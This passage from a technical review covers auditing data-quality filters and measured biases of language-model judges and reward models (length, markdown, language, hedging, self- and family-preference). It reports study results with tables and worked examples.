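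Perplexity filters raise a similar concern about rare subjects. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, describe a detailed web page about an art installation in Manchester that had high perplexity, probably because it used unusual but valid combinations of words. Their several examples from web text show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

### Length and behaviour

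A correctness check can shorten the average response in a dataset even if it doesn't measure length. Suppose that solutions to easy problems average 200 words and solutions to hard ones 600. In the earlier example with four responses per prompt, half of the responses were to easy prompts before filtering and 90% were afterwards. The average length would fall from 400 words to 240, although the solutions to each kind of problem would be as long as before. A judge that favours long answers would raise the average. A developer can distinguish these effects by comparing accepted and rejected answers to the same prompt.

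Few developers publish length distributions both before and after filtering, but Song and colleagues did. In their data, trajectories with more turns (one action by the agent and the response to it) succeeded less often, and most successful trajectories took 20 to 60 turns. They then removed the roughly 5% of successful trajectories that exceeded 100 turns or 80,000 tokens, because these risked running out of memory. The final distribution lacks the long tail of the original. Long trajectories fail more often both because their tasks are harder and because mistakes build up, so the plots can't show how much of the loss is due to difficulty.

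A time or length limit can also discard successful work. Song and colleagues examined reinforcement learning trajectories that had hit a limit before the agent submitted anything, and found that 24.3% had solved the task. They changed the rule so that the system submits the unsubmitted work automatically, and a correct solution earns half the usual reward.

Other filters favour longer trajectories. The judge in *Meta-Task* (2026) removed successful trajectories that were very short or whose provided files revealed too much of the answer. The remaining 3,221 had a mean of 20 turns and a median of 16, and none had fewer than 5. Training on them gave an average success rate 3.3 points higher than training on the larger unfiltered set, so the removed examples evidently had little value.

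*SlimSearcher* (2026), which studies web search agents, deliberately shortens its data. Among the correct trajectories for each question, it keeps the one that uses the least tool calls and text overall. This doesn't remove any further questions, because one trajectory per question remains.

*RAG-VisualRec* (2025) describes a filter that checked generated film synopses for relevance, contradictions, toxicity, perplexity and length. In its small study of 500 films, accepted and rejected synopses were about equally long, at 64 to 65 words, and the filter did not reject synopses of little-watched films more often.

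Filtering agent trajectories for success can also remove particular kinds of behaviour. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, points out that failed installations, version conflicts and abandoned repairs show how to diagnose a problem and recover from it. Such examples are scarce in training data, and keeping only successful trajectories can make them scarcer. Some may remain, because a successful trajectory can include mistakes that the agent later corrected.

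*Orchard* (2026) kept unsuccessful trajectories as well as successful ones. A success filter would have discarded at least 20,591 of the 54,118 trajectories in its largest group. Zhao and colleagues kept failed tool calls in each trajectory but did not train the model to reproduce them.

### How to audit a filter

An audit starts with a log of every rejection, including the prompt, the response, the filter responsible and the score. The log should also list prompts whose responses all failed, since these prompts don't appear in the final dataset. *RAG-VisualRec* stored every score from its film-synopsis study with the pass or fail decision, so other researchers can change a threshold and see which texts it would affect.

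The developer then divides the examples into groups, or strata, such as difficulty levels or subjects, and compares their acceptance rates. Both the share of responses accepted and the share of prompts with at least one accepted response are worth reporting, because they call for different remedies. The groups should not depend on the score that the filter uses. For example, when Zhang and colleagues had models look for faulty tests, they withheld each task's pass rate so that the models could not simply label the unsolved tasks as faulty.

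To measure a filter's bias, people also need to check a random sample of the rejected examples in each group. Suppose a filter keeps 900 of 1,000 easy examples and 400 of 1,000 hard ones. People check 100 rejects from each group and find that 10 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones are sound. This suggests that the filter rejected about 10 sound easy examples and 180 sound hard ones. If everything it kept is sound, it accepted 99% of the sound easy examples and 69% of the sound hard ones. The filter is still biased against hard examples, but the gap is about 30 percentage points, compared with 50 between the original rates of 90% and 40%. Because people checked only 100 hard rejects, the true figure for the hard group could plausibly be from 63% to 76%.

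Some of the examples that a filter keeps may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 different fixes that had passed all the tests for the tasks they audited. They showed that 26% were wrong by finding, for each one, a case where the fix broke something that had worked before. They could not determine whether another 37% were correct.

They also measured how many good attempts the tests had rejected. They switched off all the faulty checks on 20 tasks where this was possible, and 30% of the attempts that had failed then passed. Some of these may still be wrong, since fixes that pass often are. Two of the researchers also judged a sample of the tests without knowing the models' verdicts. Both agreed with 33 of the models' 45 claims that a test demanded something the task had left open. Of 30 tests that the models had not flagged, one reviewer objected to three and the other to one.

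*DKL* (2026) used a judge to filter questions and answers about two books, keeping only pairs rated a perfect 10. This cut one set from 425 pairs to 313 and the other from 2,269 to 1,554. The judge removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed, but this figure doesn't show how many well-formed pairs it also removed, or what kind they were.

Comparing two judges has a similar limit. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, two models agreed on 91% of 100 trajectories sampled before filtering. The sample therefore included examples that the filter would reject, as a good audit should. But two models can make the same mistake, and their disagreements could be concentrated among the hard cases.

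### Noisy group labels

An audit can also go wrong because the group labels are less accurate for rejected examples. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) describe this problem in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, which covers images of people rather than text or generated data. Their robots work on construction sites and must detect workers who are kneeling or bending. An automated pipeline finds people in images, estimates their joint positions, and discards estimates that are too uncertain. Only about 2% of the remaining people were in these low poses, and the researchers wanted to know whether the filter was partly responsible.

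Sorting the rejected people into pose groups by their estimated joints suggests that low poses passed the filter only 0.32 times as often as other poses, but labelling errors could explain the entire difference. Most of the rejected people had failed the filter because their joint estimates were uncertain, and bad estimates can make a standing person appear to be kneeling. When Agarwal and colleagues added similar noise to poses they trusted, a similar share came out as low poses.

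A small amount of noise is enough to cause this. For example, a filter that accepts exactly half of every group might leave 20 low poses and 980 others among the accepted samples, and the same numbers among the rejects. If noise makes 5% of the 980 other rejects look like low poses, the audit will count 69 low poses among the rejects instead of 20. The acceptance rate for low poses will then appear to be 22% instead of 50%.

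Agarwal and colleagues therefore tried four other ways to identify low poses. Two did not use the estimated joints. One of these relied on the shape of the box around each person and gave a pass-rate ratio of 0.26, and the other, an image classifier, gave 0.50. The remaining two used the joints in more limited ways and gave ratios between 0.43 and 0.66. All four ratios are well below 1, so the filter probably rejects low poses more often, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers have not yet checked any of these labels by hand on rejected images, and they recommend doing so for both accepted and rejected images.

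Audits of text filters face the same risk. If a model labels the difficulty of rejected problems, a missing number or garbled sentence may make an easy problem look hard. A developer could run a similar control by damaging some sound, easy problems in the same way and counting how many the model then labels as hard.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest using a separate filter for each purpose. A box around a kneeling worker can be accurate even if the joint estimates are poor, so they would keep the box for training the person detector and discard only the pose. They have not yet tested whether this improves detection.

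## Experiments on what language-model judges reward

The weight of 0.5 in the example of a judge that rewards style was illustrative. To find out what real judges reward, researchers change one trait of a response, such as its length, keep the content as constant as they can, and check whether the judge's verdict changes. If the two versions are equally good, an unbiased judge should call a tie or give them the same score.

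It is hard to change an answer's format or length while holding its content fixed. A list can be clearer than a paragraph, and a longer answer may explain more. A judge's preference for the edited version is therefore a bias only if the edit did not improve the answer, and the experiments differ in how well they show this.

### Formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges for biases towards formatting, length, position and their own model family. For the formatting test, a model answered 50 questions in both plain prose and markdown (a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type), keeping the content the same. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the prose version, so 0 is neutral and 1 means the judge always chose markdown. The length scores in the table work the same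 way.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The position of a response hardly affected the judges' choices. When the two responses were identical, no judge had a position-bias score above 0.04. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

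The judges might prefer markdown because it is easier to read. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers, shown in random order. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while the judges picked it between 53% (GPT-4o) and 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the time. Two people is a very small sample, and they agreed on only about half the pairs, but the gap for Gemini is too large to be due to sampling chance.

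The reply is still partly convincing. The preference for markdown was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where structure probably helps, and weakest for creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people on edited pairs and found that, of the traits it tested, they were closest on structure. People also favor some structure, but most of Soumik's judges favor it considerably more.

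### Length

Soumik tested the effect of length with 50 pairs, each containing a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (about 178 words) that elaborated without adding facts. Three judges preferred the expanded versions. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the short answers, but its score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts.

A second test compared longer answers with shorter, worse versions. Soumik cut each of 25 thorough answers to about 40% of its length. The judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time, so Claude and GPT-4o evidently do not just dislike long answers. The test is less informative about the other three judges, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also have passed.

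An earlier explanation was that judges reward information, and length only because it usually brings more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed that the quality a judge perceives depends on a sum:

$$\text{quality} \propto \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}.$$

Desirability covers traits such as correctness and consistency, which do not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. GPT-4 answers pasted three times in a row were three times as long but contained no new information, and they won less than half of their comparisons with ordinary GPT-4 answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for relevant, logical and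 detailed answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

These results support the reply that longer answers are often better. But an answer repeated three times is so obviously faulty that even a judge biased toward length might reject it. Soumik's expansions are a stricter test because they read normally and add no facts, and three judges still preferred them. Hu and colleagues' remedy was to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which removes the advantage of padding but also any credit for useful detail.

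Length seems to matter much less when nobody has edited the answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in early 2026, on pairs of ordinary model responses. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The 21 included all five of Soumik's judges, and Llama 3.3, which had favored padding most strongly, had a correlation of 0.001.

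The two findings are compatible. Ordinary responses also differ in quality, which may outweigh length, and a simple correlation does not control for it. If the longer response in a pair tends to be slightly worse, a preference for length might not show up in the correlation at all. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) controlled for some other traits, using regression on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions to separate the effect of length from the effects of citations and of how much each answer said that the other did not. People had no significant preference about length, while the Gemma and Qwen judges strongly preferred longer answers. The regression did not include a measure of correctness, so part of the judges' preference could still reflect quality.

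Reward models can also be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired a wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem with a correct one that was either about as long or nearly three times as long. An unbiased model should choose the correct answer equally often at either length. An older reward model chose it more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards long answers, chose it less often when it was long. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter favours long answers, or that a filter corrected for length is neutral.

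### Style against accuracy and safety

A judge's preference for style does the most harm if it outweighs correctness. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges to compare models' responses on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their scores for style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

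These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The compared models ranged from very weak to strong, so most good traits rose together, and a judge's overall impression may have affected its style ratings. Most models also had nearly the same safety score, which left little variation to correlate with the overall score.

Feuer and colleagues then edited the responses of their top-scoring model. They changed one important fact in each response by hand, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses in other ways without altering any facts. The wrong facts lowered the model's benchmark score by 13%, making the responses as concise as possible lowered it by 63%, and an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A filter that scored answers this way would discard many correct answers in an unusual tone and keep polished answers with serious errors. Some of the difference may be justified,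 since a long answer with one wrong fact may still be mostly useful, and heavy compression can remove helpful explanation.

The judge in that test was GPT-4o-mini, and newer models are much better at finding errors. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons labelled for objective correctness, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 96% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Better error detection removes one reason for a judge to rely on style, but a judge that can recognise an error may still give it too little weight in an overall rating.

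### Language

Translation is a cleaner way to hold content fixed. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba.

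In a second test, one answer was in English and the other was not. Zhou and colleagues measured the preference for English as a judge's accuracy when the English answer was right minus its accuracy when the other answer was right. The right answer was in each language equally often, so favouring English could not improve a judge's accuracy. Most judges still favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results varied by judge. Aya-Expanse almost always preferred English, while M-Prometheus, a judge trained for multilingual use, almost always preferred the language of the question.

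Judges may favour English answers because they prefer text with low perplexity and English is the language most familiar to them. Zhou and colleagues calculated each judge's perplexity on both answers and compared the difference with the strength of its preference. For M-Prometheus the correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge still favoured an English answer more when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English. Familiarity therefore explains only part of the language bias, and a filter that corrected only for perplexity would probably still favour English.

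### Expressions of uncertainty

Judges also mark down correct answers that express doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers of known correctness. The judge marked each answer separately as correct or incorrect, given a reference answer, which is very close to what a filter does.

GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while Llama 3 70B's fell by only three percentage points. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers than of the plain ones. Human accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

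Some hedges may deserve a penalty. A strict judge could reasonably read one of the phrases, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", as a refusal to answer. The human results suggest that people mostly ignored such phrases, though they judged only 100 answers of each kind.

Fein and colleagues found a similar effect in five reward models. The models' accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge, which is the opposite of what an honest model should learn. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that models often preferred an attempted answer to an admission that the supplied documents were insufficient.

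### How well corrections work

Soumik compared a plain judging prompt with eight corrections, which included asking for step-by-step reasoning, supplying a rubric of five criteria, taking a majority vote over several runs, and showing each pair in both orders and calling a tie if the verdicts differed. The correction that worked best on ordinary responses combined reasoning, the rubric and both orders. The table gives its agreement with human labels on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary model responses, and on LLMBar, where the worse response has superficially appealing features.

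| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |

The losses on LLMBar come largely from the rule about ties, because one response is always better and every tie is therefore a mistake. Reasoning alone avoided this problem and raised Claude's agreement on LLMBar to 87.0%.

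Corrections that improved agreement did not always reduce bias. The combined correction raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone lowered that preference to 0.49, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But it also gave GPT-4o, which had been neutral about length, a preference of 0.26 for longer answers. No correction reduced the preference for longer answers in every judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), however, found that length affected judges less when they reasoned first, so the effect of reasoning probably depends on the model.

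Telling a judge to ignore a trait may have very little effect. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction against length bias to their prompt, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. For formatting bias, a more dependable method is to convert all responses to one format before judging them, as Soumik recommends.

With a reward model, a developer can also correct the score from inside. Fein and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations $h$ before the model computed its score:

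$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This method greatly reduced the penalty for expressing doubt without significantly lowering accuracy on a general test. Afterwards, the models preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers where they had not. The same method reduced length bias but worked poorly on biases toward flattery and the writing styles of particular models.

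Correcting one bias can also worsen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalizing length pushes a model towards overconfidence by removing hedges, which take up words. The paper did not test that mechanism directly, but the possibility is a good reason to measure several traits after correcting one.

### From comparing answers to filtering them

Most of these experiments ask a judge to choose between two answers because their purpose is evaluation, but a filter often scores a single answer and keeps it if the score passes a threshold. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the same edits under both procedures. They took the answer that a judge had ranked lower and rewrote it to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the facts. The rewrite reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the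 judge compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

This suggests that biases in direct comparisons overstate the effect on a threshold filter. But a penalty changes the result of a comparison only if it drops an answer below its rival, whereas a filter discards any answer that scores below the threshold. If the threshold is a perfect score, even the smallest penalty is enough. Hedging also took 19 points off correct answers when GPT-4o judged them singly, compared with 5 points when it compared them with a wrong answer. The two tests used different tasks, but separate scoring is evidently not always safer.

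In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score single answers from 1 to 10 and added cues unrelated to quality, such as a claim that most reviewers had liked or disliked the answer. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by more than favourable ones raised them. If judges respond to tone and style in the same way, a threshold filter will reject good answers with an off-putting tone or style more often than it accepts bad answers with an appealing one.

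The results for direct comparison should carry over well to pipelines that rank several responses to a prompt and keep the best. In those pipelines, bias affects which response is kept, but every prompt stays in the dataset. A score threshold can also remove a prompt, if none of its responses pass. If a judge gives higher scores to markdown, the filter may discard more creative writing than programming, because good stories rarely have bullet points. Comparing two answers to the same question can't reveal this loss. To measure it, a developer would have to run the filter at its intended threshold on the original and edited versions of each answer, then compare the acceptance rates for each kind of prompt.

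## Judges' preference for their own and familiar text

Many pipelines use the same model, or two closely related ones, to write examples and to judge them. If the judge favours its own writing for reasons other than quality, the filter passes too many of that model's mistakes. When several models supply the examples, the filter may also reject too many good examples from the other models.

Self-preference can extend to models related to the judge, such as a smaller version from the same developer. This is called family preference. Researchers mostly attribute these preferences either to familiarity, meaning that the judge favours predictable, low-perplexity text, or to self-recognition, the judge's ability to tell its own text from other models' text.

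### Removing real differences in quality

A judge that picks its own answer 70% of the time isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Any measure of self-preference therefore needs a separate standard of quality.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. They measured how often each of eight judges agreed with votes for and against its own answers. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight, while three judges agreed slightly more often with votes against their own answers.

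This measure probably overstates GPT-4's bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the comparisons, so many of the votes against it may have been close calls or mistakes. Even an unbiased judge would agree with those votes less often than with the votes for GPT-4.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced human votes with the combined verdict of three outside models. Their bias score is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the outside models give them. When Qwen2.5-72B's answers were compared with those of Llama-3.1-70B, the outside models gave Qwen a win rate of 54.5%. Qwen gave itself 52.3% and Llama gave it 50.0%, so Qwen rated itself higher than Llama did but still underrated itself by this measure. Small models were much more biased. Qwen's version with 0.5 billion parameters overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points,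 compared with 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion. The outside models agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 test comparisons, so a measured bias of a point or two could easily come from errors in their verdicts.

A third approach, used in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is to compare only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, with each pair shown in both orders. A model's bias is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs of other models' answers.

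The results ranged from −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove general preferences for style, although they intended it to. They count each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so the baseline always equals half the share of pairs in which the judge picked the same winner twice. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them would still appear to prefer its own. The results also depend on GPT-5's and Gemini's judgments about which answers were equal.

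### Passing one's own failures

The measure closest to what a filter does comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their 12 judges applied rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was whether a program would pass a particular test. Running the program gives the true answer, so there is no room for taste. The measure is

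$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}.$$

A failure here is a criterion that an output does not meet. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with its own outputs and those of unrelated models, and a ratio of 1.5 means it passes its own failures 50% more often than theirs.

| Judge, on LiveCodeBench | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
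|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

A judge can have a high ratio without passing the most errors. GPT-5 has by far the highest ratio because it almost never passes another model's failure. Llama 4 Maverick has a modest ratio but passes twice as many of its own failures as GPT-5 does. For a developer whose examples all come from one model, the first column of percentages matters more than the ratio.

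The bias also varies by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is lenient with its own code, but in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, which used general questions, it was the model most inclined to choose other models' answers. On IFEval, where the criteria are simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but the difference from 1 was not statistically significant for most of them. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Both Llama judges were harder on themselves than on others.

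### Whether strong models are right to prefer themselves

Strong models may choose their own answers mainly because those answers are correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where every answer could be checked. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that were better at a task preferred their own answers more strongly, but they also judged more accurately.

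When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer from a pair of mathematics answers in which exactly one was right, it was correct 96.6% of the time. On the other two tasks, the largest Qwen and Llama judges were correct in between 81% and 89% of such choices. A measure that counted every choice of a judge's own answer as bias would therefore mislabel most of these choices.

When its own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still chose it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models tended to do this more often than weaker ones.

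The two results are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 96 of 100 pairs, and the judge prefers its own answer in all 96 of those and in 86% of the other four. It is then correct about 96.5% of the time when it picks its own answer, even though it misses most of its own mistakes. A filter using this judge would look accurate overall, but its errors would cluster on the questions the judge finds hard.

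A judge that can't solve a problem might fail to recognise the right answer no matter who wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* and compare a judge's verdicts with and without its own response among the options. If the judge is just as likely to choose another model's wrong answer to the same question, the problem is a lack of ability, not self-preference. The 86% figure has no such control, so some of it is probably ordinary error.

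Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty, and much of GPT-5's bias remained. They grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was at least 7 in every group where it had failures, except the easiest of those. They then considered only tests that both GPT-5's program and another model's program had failed. On these tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own program 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. These samples are small (209 and 247 shared failures), but the lower ends of the confidence intervals are above 3. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.13 in one of the groups of difficult programs, so difficulty explains more of the bias in some judges than in others.

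The counter-argument therefore holds for most of a strong model's choices but not for all of its errors. A developer who accepts that a judge's own answers are usually better can still expect the judge to miss too many of the bad ones.

### Family preference

Judging a model's output with a different model from the same family doesn't solve the problem of self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed incorrect solutions from GPT-oss-120B 11.9 times as often as incorrect solutions from unrelated models.

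*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference in four families of open models. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, but none judged its own text. The comparisons gave 9,312 judgments on 194 prompts.

The obvious measure of a judge's self-preference is how much more it supports its own family's answers than other families' answers, but across the four families this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality. Qwen, which had the best answers, appeared strongly biased, at 16 percentage points. Yi, a family from the company 01.AI, had the worst answers and appeared to have no bias.

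Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge. In the table, support is the average score a judge gives a model family's answers, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a tie or a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as half. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Family of the answers | Support from the same family's judge | Support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
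|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four families now show a preference, and Yi's is as large as Qwen's. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled.

The true preference could be larger than the differences in the table, because the judges changed their verdict with the order of the answers in 55% of pairs, and these pairs contribute nothing to those differences. Among the pairs with a consistent verdict, the average preference was 21 points instead of 6.7. But 21 points isn't a fair estimate either, because consistent pairs are a selected group and come disproportionately from the steadier judges.

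Awuni and colleagues also compared a balanced panel of all four families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The result changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Since the judges were so sensitive to order, some of these changes probably reflect unstable verdicts rather than family preference.

### Familiarity or self-recognition

Wataoka and colleagues argue that familiarity explains self-preference. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six judges in this test favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own text about as often as other models' text. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a preference for familiar text would look like self-preference.

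Wataoka and colleagues left GPT-4, the most biased judge, out of the test because its perplexity values were not available. Some newer Llama models also favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, but the researchers had no human votes on the Llama models' own answers.

In one case, a user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer began by explaining that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5's simply gave the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4, as the judge, chose its own. Wataoka and colleagues think GPT-4 may also favour answers that follow its own policies when the quality is otherwise similar.

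In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a judge could identify its own text, the more it preferred that text. This correlation doesn't rule out familiarity as the cause of the preference, because a judge might recognise its own text by how predictable it is.

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine judges with public weights, a group that excludes GPT-5 and the Claude models. To test familiarity, they took the quarter of all outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. If familiarity were the whole explanation, judges would pass their own failures and other models' failures at about the same rate within this quarter. On LiveCodeBench, they passed their own failures 1.48 times as often.

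This is evidence against familiarity as a complete explanation, but it is not very strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.61. The group is also wide, at a quarter of all outputs, and the judges' own programs may have been the most predictable in it. The ratio was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, roughly what the familiarity explanation predicts.

One study tested self-recognition by asking each judge whether it had written each output, then splitting the judge's own outputs by its answer. On LiveCodeBench, judges were 1.88 times as lenient with their own failures as with unrelated models' failures when they recognised the programs as their own, but only 0.72 times as lenient when they did not. The gap was smaller on HealthBench, where the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78, and smaller still on IFEval, where they were 1.16 and 1.09.

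The direction of cause is uncertain here too. A judge may label a program as its own because the program looks correct, and then pass it for the same reason. To test whether attribution itself affects the verdict, an experimenter could tell judges that they had or had not written a text, regardless of who wrote it.

The results on family preference more clearly support familiarity as an explanation. Awuni and colleagues found that each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer was on average about twice as probable to a judge from the same family as to one from another family. When they added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the model's scale, but was still statistically significant. They caution against reading the 61% as the share of the effect that familiarity causes. An answer may be both more predictable and better,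 and they measured probability only over the first 400 characters. Familiarity probably explains much of the preference, but no experiment so far has changed how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

If judges respond to familiar wording, rewriting the answers should reduce their bias toward their own. Chen, Wang and colleagues had a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same style before the judge compared them. The bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4 to 5.9 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. A pipeline could judge the rewritten versions and train on the originals. The remaining bias suggests that judges also favour the content of their own answers.

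Training two models on the same data can also make their judgments more alike. After Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, the two models had biases of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the developers' instruction-tuned versions. This may not improve a filter, since two judges with the same training may also miss the same flaws.

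A majority vote of judges from five families reduced GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench from 20.15 to 4.18 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. Pombal and colleagues found that the judges' quality mattered more than the number of families. Some bias remains because different judges tend to pass the same failures.

Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and used the majority choice as the verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. More than half of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%.

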